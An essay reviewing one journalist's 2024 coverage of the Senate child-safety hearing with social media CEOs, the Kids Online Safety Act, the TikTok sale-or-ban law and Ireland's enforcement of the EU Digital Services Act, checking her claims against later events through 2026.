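The Senate Judiciary Committee called the chief executives of Discord, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X to testify on January 31, 2024, about the sexual exploitation of children on their platforms. A week earlier, Miller published *Backgrounder* (2024), a guide to the hearing. It summarizes the pending bills and profiles each platform under similar headings, including its policy, detection of abuse material, user reporting and documented problems.

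Miller compares the companies' claims about child safety with other evidence. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, but Miller cites a Bloomberg report that the team responsible for reporting such material had shrunk from 20 people to fewer than ten within a month of Elon Musk's takeover. Meta advertised that it found 99 percent of the abuse material it removed before anyone reported it. But an internal presentation from 2021, disclosed in a lawsuit by New Mexico, included an estimate that 100,000 children were sexually harassed on its platforms each day.

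The guide is not much use for ranking the companies, because they publish different kinds of data. Discord counted 416,036 reports about child safety in one quarter, Snapchat counted nearly 230,000 deleted accounts in half a year, and TikTok counted 1,740 actions in a report required by EU law. Miller also wrote that 92 percent of Snapchat's users in 2020 were between 12 and 17, which looks wrong for an app with so many adult users. Two days after publication, she added details from Snapchat about its detection and reporting tools.

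Miller was more opinionated after the hearing, on the podcast *Tech CEOs Face the US Senate on Child Safety* (Hendrix, Miller and Gilani, 2024). Haajrah Gilani, a journalism student at Northwestern University, had reported from the Capitol while Miller covered the hearing from New York. Miller said the senators' "pile on" against Mark Zuckerberg had let Discord, Snap and X "off the hook", even though Snapchat had some of the most egregious cases of abuse material. She thought it made some sense to concentrate on Meta, because leaks and lawsuits had revealed more about harms on its platforms. She also pointed out, as she had in the preview, that Google was missing.

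Readers can check some of this against the long excerpts from the hearing in the published transcript. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked all five executives whether they supported the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require platforms to reduce the harms their design causes to minors. Evan Spiegel of Snap and Linda Yaccarino of X said they did, while the other three gave qualified answers. When Senator Chris Coons asked whether anyone supported a bill to give researchers more data, none of them spoke up. Snap also faced some scrutiny, as Spiegel was asked a difficult question about teenagers who had bought drugs through Snapchat.

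### The Kids Online Safety Act

Miller suspected that the hearing was partly an attempt to build support for KOSA. She said on the podcast that only Schumer's failure to bring the bill to a vote had held it up. That was about right for the Senate, which passed KOSA together with an update to the children's privacy law by 91 votes to 3 on July 30, 2024, according to Children and Screens' *Policy Update August 2024* (2024).

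The House was a bigger obstacle than she had suggested. Miller followed the bills there in monthly roundups that she and Lennett wrote with Rachel Lau and J.J. Tolentino of Freedman Consulting, a firm that works with foundations and nonprofits on technology policy. *July 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2024) covers the Senate vote. The September edition summarizes each main development and the responses from supporters and opponents, and links to further reading.

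In September, a House committee approved a version of KOSA that replaced the Senate's language on anxiety, depression, eating disorders and suicidal behavior with a reference to "inherently dangerous acts" likely to cause serious harm. Kathy Castor, a Democrat who co-led the change, admitted that it weakened the bill but hoped it would help get a vote in the full House. Lau and colleagues also covered objections from NetChoice, an industry group, which said the bills would not make anyone safer, and from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which worried that young people would lose access to information and supportive communities.

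Neither bill passed Congress that year, according to National Law Review's *Privacy and Advertising Year in Review 2024* (2025). The REPORT Act, another bill in Miller's hearing preview, became law in May 2024. It requires platforms to report more kinds of child exploitation.

The House later took up another proposal, the KIDS Act. The Washington State Attorney General's Office and a bipartisan group of other states opposed it because it would override state protections for children. In May 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee again asked social media executives to testify, this time including Google's, according to Roll Call's *Social media CEOs called to Senate Judiciary hearing* (2026). WTOP's *Tech CEOs summoned to Congress for another hearing on social media's risks* (2026) reported that lawsuits and proposed legislation were still adding pressure on the companies.

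### TikTok

On March 13, 2024, the House voted 352–65 for a bill that would ban TikTok from US app stores unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. Many senators had not said how they would vote. In *Tracker: What US Senators Are Saying About TikTok Legislation*, Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected senators' public statements, nearly all with the outlet and date.

For 19 senators they wrote "Position unknown", sometimes adding a related bill or letter, which is more useful than guessing from party or past votes. Some of the other entries rely on statements from 2023 or earlier, before the House bill existed. The dates make this easy to spot. There are also careless errors, such as placing Marco Rubio in Texas and Coons in Connecticut. (They represented Florida and Delaware.)

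The article appeared on April 11 and described the legislation as moving slowly in the Senate. Senator Josh Hawley, who supported it, expected it to fail there. But congressional leaders attached it to a $95 billion foreign aid package. The Senate passed the package 79–18, and Biden signed it on April 24.

The list is still useful for comparing what senators said with what they did. Ron Wyden had warned against moving too quickly, Cory Booker had worried about targeting one company, and Ed Markey had preferred to work on child safety across the industry. All three voted for the package, as Tubefilter's *Senators who passed the TikTok ban are realizing a lot of people won't like it* reported, and later backed a bill to give TikTok more time. The package also contained aid for Ukraine and Israel, so their votes are weak evidence that they had changed their minds about TikTok.

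On May 7, the day TikTok sued, Miller (2024) summarized the nearly 70-page complaint in *TikTok Sues US Over Law That Would Force Its Sale* and linked to the full text. TikTok's main argument was that the law violated the First Amendment. It compared its moderation of videos to a publisher's editorial decisions and argued that the government was suppressing speech in advance. It also said that Congress had offered no real evidence of a threat and could have tried something less drastic, such as industry-wide data security rules.

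Miller did not report a response from the government, although she quoted two senators who supported the law. According to the September roundup, the government's lawyers emphasized at oral argument the data TikTok collects about Americans, which they thought a foreign adversary could use to influence or exploit them. TikTok's lawyers answered that the law rested on a possible future threat and would still suppress Americans' speech.

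The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The deadline for a sale was then pushed back repeatedly. In a 2025 speech available on GovInfo, one senator complained about "unlawful, ad hoc extensions".

### Europe's Digital Services Act

Miller also covered platform regulation in Europe. The Digital Services Act took full effect on February 17, 2024, and Tech Policy Press marked its first 100 days with a series of articles. In one of them, *Q&A*, Miller (2024) interviewed John Evans, the Digital Services Commissioner at Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Several of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

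Until then, most of the attention had gone to the European Commission, which was investigating companies such as Meta and TikTok. Miller explained that national authorities had meanwhile been quietly assembling their own teams. Her interview with one of the people in charge lets readers compare the regulator's stated intentions with its later actions. By July 2026, Ireland had opened its own investigations, some of which faced procedural challenges in court. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Tech companies to face more Irish probes as minors' safety comes into focus* that Evans expected more investigations within six months, with the protection of minors as a key focus.
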